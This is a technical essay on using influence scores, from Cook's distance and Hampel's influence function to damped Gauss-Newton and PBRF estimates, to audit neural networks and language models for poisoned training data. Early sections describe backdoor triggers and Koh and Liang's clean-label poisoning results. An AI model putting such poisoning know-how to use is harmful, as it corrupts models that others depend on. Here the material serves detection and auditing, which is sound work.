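# Finding poisoned training data with influence scores: which assumptions of robust statistics hold for large neural networks

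## Influence in classical statistics and the assumptions behind it

An influence score estimates how much one training example changed a trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s for small problems, where one bad row in a table of sixteen could distort the whole analysis. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to neural networks, where it can help defend models against harmful training data. Many models learn from data that their makers did not write and cannot read in full. Some of that data may be wrong, and somebody may have planted a little of it on purpose.

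An auditor may need to check a model trained on text from many sources, most of them unknown to her, either because it has begun to give a strange answer or as a precaution. A handful of items among millions may be causing a problem. The direct way to test an item is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the item, training the model again on the rest, and looking at what changed. This requires a full training run per item, so nobody does it across a corpus for a large model. An influence score estimates the result from the existing model, without retraining. Its reliability depends on six assumptions, most of which hold without anyone having to think about them in the small regressions for which statisticians invented the method.

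A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A regression may have only a few, while a language model can have billions or more. A training example is one item the model learns from, such as a labelled image, an instruction with its answer, or a document. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the right label or next word. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples by adjusting the parameters in small steps against the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. A query is an output whose cause the auditor wants to know, such as a wrong answer, and it also has a loss and a gradient.

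### What can be wrong with a training example

Some bad examples are accidents, for example when a tired annotator marks a spam email as legitimate. These errors are called label noise.

A poisoned example is a training example that somebody inserted or altered to change what the model does. The crudest kind has a deliberately wrong label, which a reader can't tell from an accidental error. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in the corner of a picture. The model passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

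A clean-label poison is a training example with a correct label and an alteration so slight that a person checking the example would accept it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave an early demonstration on a neural network that distinguished dogs from fish. The network was trained on 1,800 images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they tried to alter a single training image, without changing its label, so that the retrained network would misclassify that test image. The alteration had to be so small that the old and new versions rounded to the same 8-bit image. They succeeded for 335 of the 591, or 57%. Altering two training images per test image raised the success rate to 77%, and altering ten caused errors on all but one of the 591.

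Those conditions favored the attacker, since the training set was small, only the network's top layer was retrained, and a separate training set was doctored for each target. Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as the number of training examples grows. But the experiment shows that reading every training example is not a sufficient audit, so an audit has to measure how the examples affected the model.

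### Cook's distance

Linear regression is about the simplest model that can be fitted to training examples. Each of $n$ observations has a response $y_i$ (a year's employment, say) and a list of explanatory values $x_i$ (that year's prices, output and population), and the model predicts the response as a weighted sum, $x_i^\top \beta$. Least squares picks the $p$ weights $\hat\beta$ that minimize the sum of squared residuals, where the residual $R_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta$ is the observed response minus the fitted one.

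By the mid-1970s an analyst who suspected a bad observation had two numbers to look at. The studentized residual $t_i$, which is the residual divided by its own standard error, is large when the response is out of line with the rest. The variance of the residual is small when the explanatory values are unusual. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, found it perplexing to have to judge both at once, and proposed a single measure: delete the observation, fit again, and see how far the whole set of weights moves. If $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ is the fit without observation $i$, Cook's distance is

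$$D_i = \frac{(\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta)^\top X^\top X\,(\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta)}{p\,s^2}.$$

Each row of the matrix $X$ holds the explanatory values for one observation, and $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the errors. Statisticians already used the same expression to draw confidence regions around $\hat\beta$, so the distance can be judged against those regions. Cook thought there may be cause for concern if deleting one observation moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% confidence region. In an uncomplicated analysis, he wanted the estimate to stay well inside the 10% region whichever observation was deleted.

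Taken literally, this means $n+1$ regressions. One is enough. Deleting a row changes $X^\top X$ by a single simple term, and there is a closed formula for the inverse of a matrix after such a change. The formula brings in the leverage of the observation,

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i,$$

a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the explanatory values lie further from everybody else's. It has a concrete meaning: raise $y_i$ by one unit, and the fitted value at that point rises by $h_i$. With it, the effect of deletion comes straight out of the original fit:

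$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(-i)} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i R_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

So influence is the squared studentized residual times a factor for leverage. Neither the residual nor the leverage is enough by itself to determine influence. Cook showed this with four invented observations, with the error variance set to 1. He gave the first two columns below and asked which observation was most likely to be critical.

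| Studentized residual $t$ | Variance of the residual, $1-h$ | Leverage $h$ | $h/(1-h)$ | $pD$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.732 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 9 |
| 5.196 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 9 |

The four observations are equally influential. In a model with three weights and 24 residual degrees of freedom, deleting any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of the 95% confidence region. Yet an analyst who looked only for outlying responses would reject the observations with residuals of 3 and 5.196 and keep the other two. Anything unusual about those two is in their explanatory values.

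Real data behave the same way. Longley's data set, a standard test for regression programs, relates employment in the years 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 has the largest studentized residual (1.83, against 1.64 for 1951 and 1.21 for 1962), and 1962 has the largest leverage. But 1951 has the largest Cook's distance, 0.61, compared with 0.47 for 1962 and 0.23 for 1956. Cook calculated that removing 1951 would move the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region. Looking for the largest residual or the largest leverage would not have singled out that year, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean conflict. An unusual observation can also be harmless. In Cook's other example, thirteen observations published by Hald, observation 10 has the highest leverage but a distance of only 0.02, because its response is almost exactly what a fit to the other observations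 would predict.

An observation with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. An auditor who looks for poisoned data by sorting the training examples from highest to lowest loss will therefore find such an observation far down the list. Koh and Liang saw both components of Cook's distance, leverage and residual, in their attack on the dog-and-fish network. The altered images had high leverage because they had moved in directions in which the other training images varied little. The best images to alter also had the equivalent of a large residual, since they were ambiguous and the model already had a high loss on them.

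Cook also measured an observation's influence on the prediction at a single point $z$. The squared change in that prediction when observation $i$ is removed, divided by the variance of that prediction, is $pD_i\,\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the fitted values at $z$ and at $x_i$. This is already an influence score for a training example on a query. It is largest when $z = x_i$, so on this scale an observation's influence on the prediction at its own location bounds its influence on every other prediction.

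### Hampel's influence function

Cook started from a suspicion about one row of a data set, whereas Frank Hampel had started from the estimators in 1968. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) collected reports of how often data are plainly wrong. A spot check on medical data in a clinic found 8 to 12% gross errors, his term for blunders such as a misplaced decimal point or a measurement of the wrong thing. In one set of seismogram readings, 5% were certainly wrong and a further 2% probably were. He thought 5 to 10% was usual. Some gross errors stand out, but others are "hidden contamination", which as a rule nobody can detect. He worried that more and more data went through computers without a competent statistician looking at it.

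The classical theory assumes that each observation is good with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and arbitrary with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The arbitrary observations may come from accident or malice, so the theory covers an attacker who controls one thousandth of a training set and can choose what those examples contain.

To find out what such values do, Hampel regarded an estimator as a function $T$ that takes a whole distribution of data, $F$, and returns a number (or a set of weights), and he differentiated it. Mix into $F$ a small share $\varepsilon$ of extra mass, all of it at one point $x$, and see how fast the estimate moves:

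$$IF(x; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ is the distribution with all its mass at $x$. This is the influence function. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used the older name and treated the subject at length. Divided by $n$, it approximates the effect of one further observation at $x$ on an estimate from $n$ observations.

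His example uses ten differences between the effects of two sleeping drugs, which textbooks had copied for decades as an example of normally distributed data. The smallest is 0.0, the next eight run from 0.8 to 2.4, and the largest is 4.6, well above the rest. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. Removing the 4.6 lowers the mean to 1.24 but leaves the median unchanged. The influence function of the mean is $x$ minus the mean, which grows without limit, so a bad value shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from it. If someone had written 46 instead of 4.6, the mean would have been 5.72. The influence function of the median $m$ is $\pm 1/(2f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the density of the data at the median. A value above the median therefore raises it by the same small amount whether that value is 4.6 or 46.

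The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is infinite for the mean and finite for the median. Ronchetti explains in the lecture slides *Introduction to Robust Statistics* that if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data is arbitrary, the worst possible bias is about $\varepsilon$ times the gross-error sensitivity.

That holds only for small $\varepsilon$, because a derivative describes small changes. For large $\varepsilon$, Hampel had a second measure, the breakdown point, which is the fraction of gross errors at which an estimator becomes completely unreliable. One bad value is enough to break down the mean, so its breakdown point is $1/n$. The median breaks down only when half the sample is bad. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed fraction of the values at each end before averaging, breaks down at that fraction. According to Ronchetti, the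 breakdown point indicates how large $\varepsilon$ can get before the influence function's linear approximation is likely to stop being useful.

Least squares turns out to be like the mean. Its influence function is

$$IF(x, y) = Q^{-1} x\,(y - x^\top\beta),$$

where $Q$ is the average of $xx^\top$. There is the residual again, and there is the part that makes leverage, and neither has a ceiling. Anybody free to write one row of the data can drag the fit as far as they like. Protection is harder to come by than it was for a single average, too. Ronchetti quotes a bound that Maronna proved in 1976 for regression M-estimators, the broad family of estimators that solve an equation with one term per observation: their breakdown point is at most one divided by the number of weights.

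### Building better estimators or finding bad data

Hampel intended the influence function as a tool for designing estimators. If the function shows that an observation's influence can grow without limit, a statistician can change the estimator to bound it. The Huber estimator, for example, treats observations near the centre as the mean does and caps the influence of those further out. Ronchetti gives its efficiency on perfectly normal data as 95% of the mean's when the cap is at 1.345 standard deviations, compared with 64% for the median. The estimator therefore gives up little efficiency to limit the damage from bad observations, and its user doesn't need to identify them.

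Cook kept least squares and looked for observations, such as the one for 1951, that strongly influenced the fit. Ronchetti summarises robustness as a safeguard against deviations from the assumptions, and diagnostics as a way to find and identify them. An auditor looking for poisoned data shares Cook's diagnostic purpose. Her model has already been trained on an ordinary loss, with no limit on any example's influence, and she wants a list of suspect examples. However, the score she will compute is based on Hampel's derivative, which comes from robust statistics.

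Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, wrote that the influence curve had helped people to formulate robust estimators, but that for diagnosis "it may be more of a hindrance than a help". The analyst has to construct the curve for an unknown true distribution, choose one of the curve's many sample versions, and then choose a norm to turn a vector into a single number. He thought these steps tended to obscure the problem even in ordinary regression, and were also an annoyance in more complicated models.

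In the same paper, however, Cook argued for studying small changes. Instead of deleting a case, he gave it a weight $w$ and gradually lowered it from 1 to 0. He plotted the result for two cases with equal Cook's distances $D$, so the two curves meet at $w=0$. Case A has a leverage $h$ of 0.95 and case B a leverage of 0.01. Lowering B's weight changes the fit immediately, while lowering A's has little effect until the weight is close to 0. The curvature of the graph at full weight is $2(1-h)^2\,pD$, which is $2(0.05)^2\,pD$ for A and $2(0.99)^2\,pD$ for B, nearly 400 times as much.

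Cook concluded that deletion alone is not sufficient for concerns other than gross errors. For someone who is concerned with gross errors, the same graph shows a weakness of measurements made at full weight, such as Hampel's derivative. Deleting A changes the fit exactly as much as deleting B, but such a measurement would barely detect A.

### From regression to any loss

The derivative requires a loss and a minimum, but not a regression. Koh and Liang give the standard derivation for any model that minimises an average loss, and credit the result to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

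Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and $J(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ for the average over the training set. Training has produced $\hat\theta$, the parameters that minimise $J$. Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

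Every example starts with weight $1/n$, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$. The definition treats the trained model as a function of the weights on the data, so it assumes *repeatability*, meaning that the same data always leads to the same model.

At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

$$0 = \nabla J(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon).$$

Nobody knows $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$, so the next step expands both gradients around the known $\hat\theta$. With $\Delta = \hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$,

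$$0 \approx \nabla J(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \big(\nabla^2 J(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\big)\Delta.$$

The expansion contains second derivatives, so these must exist (*smoothness*). It also drops all terms above first order in $\Delta$, which is justified only if $\Delta$ is small (*linearity*).

The first term, $\nabla J(\hat\theta)$, is zero if $\hat\theta$ is a minimum, a condition called *stationarity*. If training stopped early, a nonzero gradient remains in the equation and mixes with the effect of $z$.

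What remains is to solve for $\Delta$. Write $H = \nabla^2 J(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss, and keep only terms proportional to $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Dividing by $H$ is possible only if it has an inverse, and the result describes a move to *the* new minimum only if there is one and no more. Both follow from *positive curvature*, a loss surface that bends upwards in every direction. (Where the surface is flat or bends down, practitioners add a small positive number to the diagonal of $H$, which they call damping.)

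Removal means $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so the parameters move by about $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Linearity is at work here a second time, since a slope measured at $\varepsilon=0$ now stands for the whole distance between full weight and none. The chain rule then turns the shift in parameters into a shift in the loss on a query $q$:

$$S(z,q) = \frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

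This is the influence score. A positive score means that removing $z$ would raise the loss on the query, so $z$ supports the query output. A negative score means the opposite. Koh and Liang define their basic quantity with the opposite sign. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example, so it does not affect rankings.

The formula generalizes Cook's two ingredients, the residual and leverage. The gradient of the training example corresponds to the residual. In logistic regression, it is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The inverse Hessian corresponds to leverage, and Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. $H$ is large, and its inverse small, along directions in which the other examples strongly constrain the parameters. Where they carry no information about a direction, nothing limits how far a single example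 can move the parameters along it. When the loss is half the squared residual and the query is the example itself, the score is $R_i^2 h_i$. An example's score on its own loss is called its self-influence, which is never negative when the curvature is positive.

In an example of a query from the same paper, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the learned weights, since 14 features had a larger weight than the feature marking a patient as a child. They therefore used the error on a randomly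 chosen misclassified child as the query and scored every training patient. The four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative scores. The four records were not planted to do harm, but an auditor tracing a bad output back to its training data would hope for a similar result.

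### The six assumptions

The last assumption is *additivity*, which matters because the derivation removed one example and an auditor will often want to remove fifty. If several examples get extra weight at once, the same first-order expansion gives a sum with one term per example. Adding up a group's scores is therefore valid only to the extent that the terms the expansion dropped, which include all interactions between examples, are negligible.

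| Assumption | What has to be true | Where the derivation uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Training stopped at a minimum of the average loss | The term $\nabla J(\hat\theta)$ disappears |
| Positive curvature | That minimum is unique and the Hessian is invertible | Solving for $\Delta$ with $H^{-1}$ |
| Smoothness | The loss is twice differentiable in the parameters | Expanding the gradients around $\hat\theta$ |
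| Linearity | Removing one example is a small change | Dropping higher powers of $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$, then going all the way to $\varepsilon=-1/n$ |
| Additivity | A group's effect is the sum of its members' effects | Adding scores across examples |
| Repeatability | The same data gives the same model | Treating $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ as a function of the weights |

Koh and Liang state the first four assumptions explicitly: the parameters minimise the loss, the loss is twice differentiable, it is strictly convex, and the model does not change too much. They did not need to state repeatability, because a strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, so every training run that reaches it ends with the same parameters. Repeatability becomes a separate assumption only when the loss is not strictly convex.

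Least squares is a good test case because four of the six assumptions hold exactly in Cook's setting. The fit is a true minimum, the full-rank data matrix makes it unique and the Hessian invertible, the squared loss is infinitely differentiable, and the same data always give the same weights. Additivity can still fail, and Cook knew of one consequence, masking, in which several outliers together make each one look harmless. The error from linearity can be calculated exactly. When one observation is removed, the influence function predicts a shift of size $(X^\top X)^{-1}x_iR_i$, and Cook's formula for the true shift is the same expression divided by $1-h_i$. For his four invented observations, the true shifts are therefore 10, 4, 2 and 1.33 times the predicted ones, and the prediction falls furthest short for the observation with the least suspicious residual.

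Classical theory could ignore this correction because the leverages in a regression always add up to $p$, the number of weights. When $n$ grows and $p$ stays fixed, the average leverage $p/n$ goes to zero, and so does the correction. The correction remains when $n$ is not much larger than $p$. Longley's regression has seven weights, counting the constant, and sixteen years of data, so its average leverage is 0.44. The Cook's distance for 1951 is more than two and a half times that for 1956. Multiplying each distance by $(1-h_i)^2$ gives the value that the derivative alone would have produced, which is 0.09 for 1951 and 0.10 for 1956. The derivative therefore ranks 1956 above 1951.

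## Scoring examples from the final model

Neural networks violate several of the derivation's assumptions. Training usually stops while the loss is still falling, so the gradient at the final parameters is not zero. The loss surface curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and is nearly flat in most. The Hessian is also hard to work with because of its size, with a trillion entries for a network of a million parameters. Computing inverse-Hessian scores therefore requires a way to handle both the size of the matrix and the directions with negative curvature.

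### Multiplying by an inverse that nobody computes

Building and inverting the Hessian $H$ for $p$ parameters and $n$ examples takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoided both steps, since the score requires only the product of $H^{-1}$ and one vector. They used the Hessian-vector product $Hv$, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. For a single example, computing $Hv$ takes about as long as computing the gradient and doesn't require storing $H$.

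Because the Hessian is symmetric, its inverse can multiply either gradient in the score. Koh and Liang applied it to the query's gradient, computing $u = H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ once. Each training example then required one gradient and one dot product with $u$. This suits an auditor who has one bad output and many possible causes.

They found $u$ in two ways. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving linear systems, searches for the vector $t$ that minimises $\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$, which is $H^{-1}v$. Every step needs a pass through the whole training set. The faster way rests on a series that holds once the loss has been scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1:

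$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$$

The LiSSA algorithm starts from $u_0 = v$ and repeats $u_j = v + (I - H_j)\,u_{j-1}$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example or a small batch. It averages several such runs to reduce the noise. On a logistic regression with 55,000 images of digits, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate scores while drawing fewer examples than the training set contains. Even a single run identified the most influential images.

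Both methods require positive curvature. If $H$ has negative curvature in some direction, the function that conjugate gradients is meant to minimise has no minimum, because its value falls without limit as $t$ moves along that direction. In LiSSA, a curvature of −0.1 makes the factor $1-H$ equal to 1.1, so after a hundred steps the latest term is nearly 14,000 times the first.

Koh and Liang had less trouble with corners, the points where a function has no second derivative. Many networks contain units whose output has one. They studied the problem on a linear classifier with the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the classifier gets an example right. The loss is a straight line on either side of its corner, so its second derivative there is zero however close an example is to the corner, and the scores came out much too large. Koh and Liang kept the trained weights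 and replaced the hinge with the smooth curve $t\log(1+e^{(1-m)/t})$ only for scoring. With $t = 0.001$ the curve is almost indistinguishable from the hinge, yet the predicted effects correlated at 0.95 with those measured by retraining. A failure of the smoothness assumption therefore looks repairable by smoothing the corners only for scoring.

### What damping does to a score

Koh and Liang handled negative curvature with damping, which adds the same small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. They tested it on a small convolutional network for classifying digits, with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 iterations the network had not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the predicted changes in loss correlated at 0.86 with the measured ones. They measured each change by removing an example and training for another 30,000 steps from the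 existing parameters, which is a less demanding test than retraining from scratch.

They also argued about the role of stationarity that, close to a minimum, the leftover gradient $g$ shifts the parameters by the same amount, $-H^{-1}g$, whichever example the auditor removes. The shift therefore leaves the comparison between examples roughly intact. This argument does not apply far from a minimum.

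Damping can change a score completely, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose that the loss has a curvature of 2 along the first parameter and −0.1 along the second, and that the training example and the query both have the gradient $(1,1)$. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, the undamped score is

$$\frac{1\cdot 1}{2} + \frac{1\cdot 1}{-0.1} = 0.5 - 10 = -9.5.$$

The score of −9.5 implies that the example works against the query output. With a damping of 0.2, the curvatures become 2.2 and 0.1, the score becomes $0.45 + 10 = 10.45$, and the same example now appears to strongly support the output. Since the two gradients are identical, the score is also the example's self-influence. A self-influence of −9.5 would mean that the model does better on an example after it is removed from the training set, which makes no sense at a true minimum.

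The table adds a rival training example B with the gradient $(3,0)$, which has no component in the troublesome direction.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A, gradient (1,1) | Score of B, gradient (3,0) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.5 | 1.5 | B |
| 0.05 | −19.5 | 1.5 | B |
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 1.4 | A |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | A |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | B |

Every row uses the same model and data. A little damping makes the problem worse because it moves the curvature of −0.1 closer to zero, where its inverse grows without bound. With very heavy damping, the curvature has little effect, and the score is roughly the dot product of the two gradients divided by $\lambda$.

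The auditor's choice of damping therefore affects the scores. To guarantee a positive definite matrix, $\lambda$ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature, and customary values can be far too small. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a most negative curvature of about −5 in an image network, and puts ordinary damping at around $10^{-4}$. It would be sensible to score the corpus at several values of $\lambda$ and to distrust any example's rank if it depends on the choice. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) finds that agreement with retraining often rises to a single peak and then declines as damping increases, and proposes a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining.

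### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Adding a large number to the Hessian is a crude way to get rid of negative curvature. A better way begins by looking at where that curvature comes from. A network turns parameters into outputs, and the loss turns outputs into a number. Write $y_i(\theta)$ for the outputs on training example $i$, $J_i$ for the matrix of their slopes with respect to the parameters, and $\ell_i(y)$ for the loss as a function of the outputs. The Hessian then splits into two parts:

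$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top\, \nabla^2\ell_i\, J_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial y_{ik}}\,\nabla^2_\theta\, y_{ik}}_{R}.$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs were linear in the parameters. $R$ contains the curvature of the outputs themselves, weighted by how steeply the loss still changes with each output. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, are convex in the outputs. With a convex loss, $G$ has no negative curvature, so any negative curvature in $H$ must come from $R$.

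Practitioners drop $R$ and use $G + \lambda I$. If $R$ accounts for all the negative curvature in the two-parameter example, the second diagonal entry of $G$ might be 0. With a damping of $\lambda = 0.2$, example A then scores $0.45 + 5 = 5.45$. Its self-influence can no longer be negative for any positive $\lambda$, but its size still depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.002$, the score is about 500. Large networks have many directions of nearly zero curvature, so the auditor's choice of $\lambda$ still matters.

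### The proximal Bregman response function

On the face of it, $G+\lambda I$ is a convenient substitute for the matrix that the theory requires. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the resulting score is a good estimate of something other than leave-one-out retraining. They called that something the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training happened to stop, and $\varepsilon = -1/n$ for removing $z$ as before, it is

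$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\, y_i(\theta^s)\big) \;+\; \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s).$$

The sum over $D_i$ replaces the training loss. Each $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence: the change in loss from the old outputs to the new ones, minus the change predicted by a linear approximation at the old outputs. For half the squared error, it equals $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$. It is zero when the outputs don't change and never negative when the loss is convex, so it penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising it is equivalent to training on the model's own current predictions instead of the real labels.

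The term $\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ represents removing $z$. When $\varepsilon$ is negative, minimising the whole expression raises the loss on $z$. The last term, the proximity term, penalises moving the parameters away from $\theta^s$, and its strength is called the damping.

When $\varepsilon = 0$, nothing pushes the model anywhere, and $\theta^s$ is the minimum whether or not training had converged. The definition thus satisfies the stationarity assumption by construction. Taking the derivative at that point gives

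$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta^s \approx -\varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

The matrix $R$ drops out because the network's second derivatives are multiplied by the slope of $D_i$ with respect to the outputs, which is zero at the old outputs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped Gauss-Newton score is an exact influence for this objective and an approximation only for the original one. The assumption of positive curvature also holds, because of $G$ and $\lambda$. Repeatability is not an issue, since the calculation starts from one given model. Linearity is still an assumption.

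The drawback is that the PBRF describes a different counterfactual from leave-one-out retraining. Retraining produces the model that would exist if $z$ had never been in the corpus. The PBRF describes the existing model after it has been adjusted slightly to increase its loss on $z$, with penalties for changing its parameters or its outputs on other examples. If an attacker planted fifty examples with the same trigger, scoring one of them involves a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the other forty-nine, which favors keeping the backdoor.

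### How far the score is from retraining

Bae and colleagues divided the gap between leave-one-out retraining and the computed score into five steps. For each model, they removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and recorded how much each step changed the network's outputs on the training set.

The comparison starts with a network retrained from its original random starting point without the example. Continuing from the trained parameters instead can lead to a different minimum if the loss has several, and this difference is the warm-start gap. Adding the proximity term produces the proximity gap. Replacing the training loss with the Bregman term produces the non-convergence gap, which arises because extra training on an unfinished model lowers the loss on everything, apart from any effect of removing the example. Replacing the network with its linear approximation and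 the loss with a quadratic one adds the linearisation error. Solving the resulting equations with LiSSA adds the solver error.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumour data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
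| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the networks have different kinds of output. For logistic regression, where the classical assumptions hold, the discrepancy vanishes. For the neural networks, nearly all of it lies in the first three columns. Bae and colleagues called these differences "gaps" rather than errors because each is between correct solutions to different problems. Consistent with these results, the scores tracked the PBRF closely on five networks for digits, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99, but bore little relation to the results of retraining.

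The defence of influence scores is persuasive for the non-convergence gap. An auditor doesn't want to know how a few more epochs would change the model, so a test that mixes this effect with the effect of removing examples is a poor one. The warm-start gap is harder to defend. If the auditor plans to delete the suspect examples and train again from scratch, she cares about the retrained model, but the score describes a different one.

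The proximity gap depends partly on the analyst, who chooses the damping strength $\lambda$. When Bae and colleagues increased the damping, the linearisation and solver errors fell, but the proximity gap widened. Heavy damping therefore makes the estimate more accurate, but it also keeps the change being estimated small. Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and wider networks had a smaller linearisation error. Removing a larger share of the training data raised the linearisation error sharply, which makes the estimates less reliable for judging a large batch of suspect examples together.

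The transformer is the only language model among them and the only model with a sizeable linearisation error, about a sixth of its proximity gap. It had two layers and was trained for ten epochs, so it gives only weak evidence about how well the linear approximation holds in a large language model. The PBRF has nevertheless become the usual target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it together with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix to score training text for models of up to 52 billion parameters. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions.

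### Where the prediction fades

Schioppa and colleagues kept the Hessian and proved that the theory holds without convexity, provided that the Hessian has an inverse. If training stopped at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, then slightly changing the weight of one example moves that point a small distance, and the influence formula gives the direction. If the old point was a strict local minimum, the new one is too when the change is small enough. Where the Hessian has no inverse, they recommend holding the parameters fixed along the flat directions and working only in the directions of largest curvature, positive or negative.

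Retraining may never reach the new stationary point. In the two-parameter example, suppose that training stopped exactly at the saddle, where both slopes are zero. With $z$ removed, the new stationary point is at $(0.5, -10)/n$, and moving there changes the query loss by $-9.5/n$, which is the undamped score. But this point is a maximum along the second parameter, so gradient descent moves away from it. As training continues without $z$, the query loss rises by about $1.5/n$ by the time the learning rates of all the steps add up to 1, by $10.6/n$ at a total of 7, and by $64/n$ at a total of 20. The undamped score has the wrong sign throughout. A damping of 1 gives about the right value for the shortest of these continuations and a damping of 0.2 for the middle one, but no single damping value fits all three.

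The growth in this example is exponential, and Schioppa and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Let two runs start from the same parameters and differ only by a weight $\varepsilon$ on some examples. After $T$ steps with learning rates $\eta_t$, the distance between their parameters is at most

$$C\,\varepsilon \sum_{t<T}\eta_t\,\Big(1 + \exp\big(2A\textstyle\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\big)\Big),$$

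where $C$ reflects how strongly the extra weight changes the gradients and $A$ how fast the loss and its gradient can vary. An upper bound might be far too pessimistic, so they checked it. They took partly trained copies of BERT, a language model that they were training to classify film reviews, and of an image classifier. In each case they continued training with extra weight on 16 examples, and kept the order of the data and all random choices identical between runs. The parameters did diverge exponentially, quickly at first and then at a slower exponential rate.

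To test what this does to the scores, they then picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They lowered the weight of each training example in turn, continued training, and at every step compared the 512 changes in loss with the scores from the starting point. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes well for a few steps, but the correlation soon dropped and hovered around zero. For the image classifier, the correlation was weaker from the start and declined steadily. Training was deterministic, so random variation between runs cannot explain these results.

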